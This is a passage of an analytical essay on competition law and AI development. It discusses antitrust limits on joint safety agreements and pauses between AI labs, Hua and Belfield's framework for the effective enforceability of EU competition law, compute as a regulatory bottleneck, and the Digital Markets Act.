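The EU replaced its research exemption on 1 July 2023 but kept the 25 percent limit, so the example of partners with 20 and 10 percent has the same result today. The Commission also rewrote its guidelines on cooperation between competitors and added a chapter on sustainability agreements. That chapter sometimes allows companies to count benefits to wider society if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers in the market concerned.

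This could help safety agreements, since an AI accident may hurt people who never bought the product. But the chapter deals with aims such as cutting pollution and protecting human rights, so a developer would have to argue by analogy. The developer would still have to prove the benefit, and the new guidelines don't make it easier to show that a slower race prevents accidents.

### The American debate

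Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that US antitrust policy could accommodate joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources without giving up its core principles. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked for clarity on what antitrust law allows, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare.

American law already has a partial model for such cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, and companies that notify the authorities risk paying only actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, gives the economic reason for encouraging joint research: companies usually cannot capture the full value of basic discoveries, because others benefit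 too. This reasoning supports joint work on safety techniques but does little to help companies that want to agree to do less research.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

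Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down and so making paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The case closely resembles the situation Hua and Belfield warned OpenAI about, though it falls under American law. The plaintiffs will need to show more than a shared opinion that AI should slow down, because executives can hold that opinion without any of them promising to act on it.

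Other critics oppose any special treatment. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The leading company loses less from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up does.

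The 2021 article gives the critics some support. Most of its fourteen forms of cooperation need only careful design to be lawful, so a broad exemption would mainly benefit the few that limit output, which pose the greatest danger to customers. But those few include the agreements most likely to slow a race. If these agreements are worth having, someone other than the companies could set the terms, which is one reason to prefer legislation to a waiver.

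### Anthropic's delay as a test case

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions), and that no specific incident prompted the decision. Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's measures as "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

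Hua and Belfield's distinction can be applied to this decision, though they did not write about it. If Anthropic decided alone, there was no agreement and Article 101(1) does not apply. If Anthropic had offered to wait until March provided OpenAI did the same, and OpenAI had accepted, the two would have agreed to limit output. They could then have breached Article 101(1) even if both had gone on training as before. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

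If an authority decided from the September statements that the companies had reached an understanding that month, it could treat the November delay as Anthropic carrying out its part. The public record offers little evidence of such an understanding. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, but a company can support regulation without promising to stop training.

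With Anthropic pausing alone, a rival that kept training through December would gain six weeks on it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic could ask the rival to wait as well, but Hua and Belfield tell companies not to have that conversation.

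## The 2022 and 2023 work on whether competition law can keep up with AI

In an August 2022 essay on Verfassungsblog, Hua and Belfield ask whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI advances. According to a note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, Hua was the first author and a full-length paper was forthcoming. A paper with nearly the same title followed in August 2023 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

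Both texts are about "effective enforceability", the authors' term for how well competition law achieves its objectives in practice. The essay focuses on four factors:

1. Jurisdiction: the conduct falls within the law's reach, and state immunity, for example, does not protect it.
2. Gaps: the law as written and as courts apply it does what legislators intended, without loopholes.
3. Detection: regulators have the independence, resources and expertise to find a breach and prove it.
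4. Remedies: the sanction or order repairs the harm.

Failure on any one of them can make enforcement ineffective. For example, a regulator achieves little if it wins its case after the victims have gone out of business.

### What the Commission can do

In the 2021 article, the authors describe the Commission's powers more fully, partly to answer the objection that a rich AI company could treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

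The Commission can act against a company based anywhere in the world if its conduct has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and Google was fined €4.3 billion in the 2018 Android case. The Commission can also order a company to stop, to supply others on particular terms or, if milder remedies would not be enough, to sell assets. A company that disobeys risks further penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. Microsoft's penalties for disobeying came to €280.5 million, which an EU court later reduced by €39 million.

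Rivals detect many breaches of competition law. Hua and Belfield write that powerful complainants drove many Commission investigations, including those into Google and Microsoft. A rival that took part in early talks about an unlawful agreement can also supply evidence.

The main weakness is that investigations take years. Hua and Belfield say that the Google Search investigation lasted eight years, but their footnote cites a different Google case, on AdSense, which the Commission decided in 2019. The Commission decided the Google Shopping case in 2017, about seven years after it began investigating the company. Either period is very long in AI, since GPT-2 was less than eight years old in late 2026. The Commission can impose interim measures during an investigation if competition faces serious and irreparable damage, as it did against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, but it has rarely used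 this power.

### Capability, speed, system design and type of developer

The essay then takes six features of AI development and asks how each would affect enforcement if the others stayed the same.

Enforcement gets harder as AI becomes more capable. A company with transformative AI could use it to hide a cartel or the extent of its own market power, for instance through better communications or more elaborate financial structures. Conspicuous profits might provoke a backlash and an investigation, but less visible ones might lead to "extreme regulatory capture", in which the regulator loses the will to bring a case. Hua and Belfield consider only how the company would use AI. A regulator could also use it, for example to search millions of internal documents, so the gap between the two sides' tools probably matters more than the general level of capability.

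Faster development also weakens enforcement. New products may cause harm in ways existing rules don't cover, and a fine that arrives years later cannot bring back competitors that have left the market. By then the offender may have earned enough to make the breach worthwhile.

Hua and Belfield compare a single goal-directed agent with "Comprehensive AI Services", a collection of separate services that communicate through defined channels. The collection is easier to police because a regulator can watch the channels and could turn individual services into independent companies. Nobody can divide a single agent this way, but a developer can copy one. Hua and Belfield nearly make this point when they note that several companies could each have their own agent.

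Competition law is easier to apply to private AI developers than to states. A private company selling AI is an undertaking, so competition law applies to it. A state, or a company linked to one, may be able to claim sovereign immunity, but that immunity does not cover commercial acts, so a state-owned company selling subscriptions would gain little from it. The law is harder to apply to a private company that has begun to act like a state.

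The other two variables, the number of developers and the key inputs to AI, rest on more debatable reasoning.

### Whether a monopoly is easier to police

Hua and Belfield suggest that enforcement may be more effective against a single leading developer than in a market with tens or hundreds of developers. A regulator can more easily show that a monopolist has market power, and it would examine the monopolist's acquisitions more strictly. But they add that a monopoly could concentrate technology, wealth and power, which might weaken enforcement.

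The first part of this is right, but being dominant is not unlawful, so the regulator must still prove an abuse. A monopolist also has few or no rivals left to complain, and according to the 2021 article, complaints from rivals prompted the Google and Microsoft cases. Remedies are also weaker, since an order to treat competitors fairly does little once they have gone. Given the added risk of regulatory capture, a monopoly seems easier to identify but harder to act against.

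The essay also describes a market of three to five developers, which is closest to the present one, but does not address whether enforcement would be easier or harder there. Such a market could be difficult for a regulator because there may be no single dominant company, and a few companies can follow each other's moves without making an agreement that would fall under Article 101.

### Whether computing power is easier to regulate

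In the essay, Hua and Belfield name algorithmic innovation, computing power (compute) and data as three key inputs to AI. They expect competition law to work better if compute is the bottleneck, because regulators can measure compute more easily and transfer it between companies.

They gave a fuller argument the next day in *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog. Chips and data centres are physical, bulky and countable, whereas engineers can resign and the value of data depends on how unusual, accurate and recent it is and on what its owner may lawfully do with it. Privacy law can also obstruct an order to share data. The supply chain for compute is also very concentrated. One company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and three companies held 61 percent of the cloud computing market.

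Belfield and Hua published a 2023 workshop paper, also called *Compute and Antitrust*. It describes a possible remedy of splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality. Its main case study is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the Commission found the promise inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation. American and British regulators also opposed the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it. The case shows that regulators can stop a takeover in this supply chain. It is weaker evidence that they could divide an existing company, because keeping two businesses apart is much simpler than separating staff, software and customers that have grown together.

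Talent seems harder to regulate than compute. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reports that companies have acquired entire teams of AI engineers from other companies. A regulator could order a buyer to sell a data centre, but it could not make the engineers want to work for their old employer again.

Compute is also easy to miscount. The 2022 version of *Compute and Antitrust* gives Intel 62 percent of the market for graphics processors and Nvidia 20 percent. Those shares make sense only if they include the basic graphics chips in ordinary PCs, and they don't show who supplied the chips for training large AI models. The 2023 version describes Nvidia as the most important supplier.

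A larger problem is that the essay starts with algorithmic innovation as one of three inputs but leaves it out when comparing compute with data and talent. If one developer can do with 10,000 chips what takes its rival 60,000, a regulator who counts chips will rank them in the wrong order.

This does not refute Hua and Belfield's claim, which applies only if compute is the bottleneck. A regulator can also demand a developer's own records instead of relying on outside estimates. It could learn from those records how much compute the company has, but it would need other evidence to judge how much market power that compute brings.

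### One company, four factors

Suppose an American company develops, within eighteen months, a system that can do most office work. It offers the system to European businesses only if they use no competing AI.

Jurisdiction is the easiest issue because the company sells in the EU, which allows the Commission to act. If the US government took a large stake, the company might claim immunity, but immunity would not normally cover a commercial act such as selling office software.

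A gap in the law is also unlikely where an exclusivity condition is explicit, since the Commission has punished exclusivity payments before, notably with a €997 million fine on Qualcomm. If the company dropped the condition but its system worked badly alongside competing products, the Commission would have to establish whether that was a technical limitation or a way of excluding rivals, and existing case law might not settle the question.

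To prove abuse of dominance, the Commission would also have to define the market. It might be AI office software, all office software, or office work in general, including work done by people. The company's share would differ greatly depending on the definition. Rivals still in business could help with evidence.

On remedies, a hypothetical example shows why stopping a practice early can be far more effective than raising the fine. If the company has a worldwide turnover of €300 billion, the maximum fine is €30 billion. If the exclusivity earns it an extra €20 billion a year and the case takes eight years, it gains €160 billion and keeps at least €130 billion after the fine. If the Commission instead stops the practice after one year with an interim order, the company gains €20 billion, which is less than the maximum fine.

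The company in this example is highly capable, fast, private and dominant. Some of these features make competition law easier to enforce and others make it harder, and Hua and Belfield give no rule for combining them. Their six variables would produce 64 combinations even if each had only two settings, which the essay does not work through. Their conclusion that enforceability "remains strong in many scenarios" is therefore a judgement about the variables taken one at a time.

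### From the essay to the 2023 paper

The abstract of the conference paper *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios* (2023) restates the essay's question and points to the growing concentration of economic and political power in a few AI companies. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could reinforce that concentration. The essay appeared three months before ChatGPT and did not discuss generative AI as a market. The abstract also brings in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and lists five variables, leaving out system design.

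According to the abstract, competition law would struggle against the largest companies in some scenarios. The essay already included a similar warning, that the law "could be significantly weakened" in some scenarios. The abstract sounds gloomier because it gives more prominence to the companies that might escape the law, while the essay puts the law's continuing strength first.

### The partnerships that regulators cleared

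In their 2023 workshop paper, Belfield and Hua pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had made "compute partnerships" with Microsoft and Google, and that the start-ups' dependence on these larger companies could extend the larger companies' dominance into new markets. Competition authorities had similar suspicions, and according to Bruegel, France, Portugal, Hungary, the UK and the US opened investigations into agreements between AI start-ups and big technology companies.

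The UK and EU reviewed several partnerships under their merger rules. The law firm Linklaters reports in *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* that every review ended in unconditional clearance.

Hua and Belfield's framework doesn't show whether that was a success. A regulator may clear a partnership because it is harmless, in which case the law worked. It may also clear one because the partners stopped short of anything the law treats as a merger, or because nobody can yet prove harm in so new a market. Nvidia's attempt to buy all of Arm was plainly a merger case, but a deal in which a cloud company invests in a developer and supplies it with chips is harder to classify. Linklaters says the reviews clarified how merger rules may apply to such arrangements, so they may at least have narrowed a gap in the law.

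### The Digital Markets Act and AI

The DMA is the EU's own response to slow enforcement. But *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) pointed out that the DMA did not address AI, while gatekeepers were starting to emerge in generative AI.

The European Commission found the DMA "fit for purpose" in its first review of the law, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), and proposed no revision. By then it had designated seven gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the 23 services on its list was a stand-alone AI model or a cloud computing service.

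The DMA can still reach AI indirectly. In its *DMA Review* questions and answers, the European Commission says the rules already cover AI that is integral to a designated service, such as a search engine. It will also consider whether to designate some separate AI services as "virtual assistants", an existing category in the law. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as gatekeepers in cloud computing. Two months later it opened proceedings to specify how Alphabet must share search data and make its systems work with other companies' AI services.

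The DMA's record on speed is mixed. The Commission opened investigations into Apple, Meta and Alphabet in March 2024 and fined Apple and Meta thirteen months later, much faster than in the old Google cases, but the Alphabet investigation was still open in April 2026. Gatekeepers first had to comply with the DMA in March 2024, more than three years after it was proposed in December 2020, and an AI company could become dominant in less time.

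ICLE, an American think tank, argues that ordinary competition law will adapt to new technology better than the DMA, because its standards are open-ended while the DMA's specific rules may soon be out of date. One of the experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, likewise pointed out that courts can interpret existing law according to its purpose. This flexibility is a good reason to expect fewer gaps under the older law, but cases would still take as long.

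### Acting before harm is certain

Hua and Belfield judge regulators partly by whether they can detect a breach and bring a successful case. The article *Synthetic futures and competition law* instead argues that competition authorities should apply the precautionary principle to AI, which would allow them to act against a serious threat before they have full proof of harm. It also maintains that this principle is a more accurate description of what authorities already do than the usual account.

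A regulator taking a precautionary approach to the AI partnerships might have imposed conditions, such as requiring the cloud company to supply other developers on fair terms. That would reduce the damage from delay, which is the law's greatest weakness under Hua and Belfield's framework. But regulators would sometimes burden harmless deals, and a start-up that cannot get chips from a larger partner may not survive to compete with it.

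Some critics want less intervention. Pryor, in *What happens when digital competition policy meets AI?*, argues that past interventions in digital markets often rested on faulty economics, and that repeating them could undermine the safe development of advanced AI. Hua and Belfield write that competition law can help make AI "safe and beneficial", but their four factors measure only whether the law achieves its own objectives. A regulator could do well on all four, keep five developers competing vigorously, and so speed up the race that the 2021 article's cooperation proposals were meant to slow.
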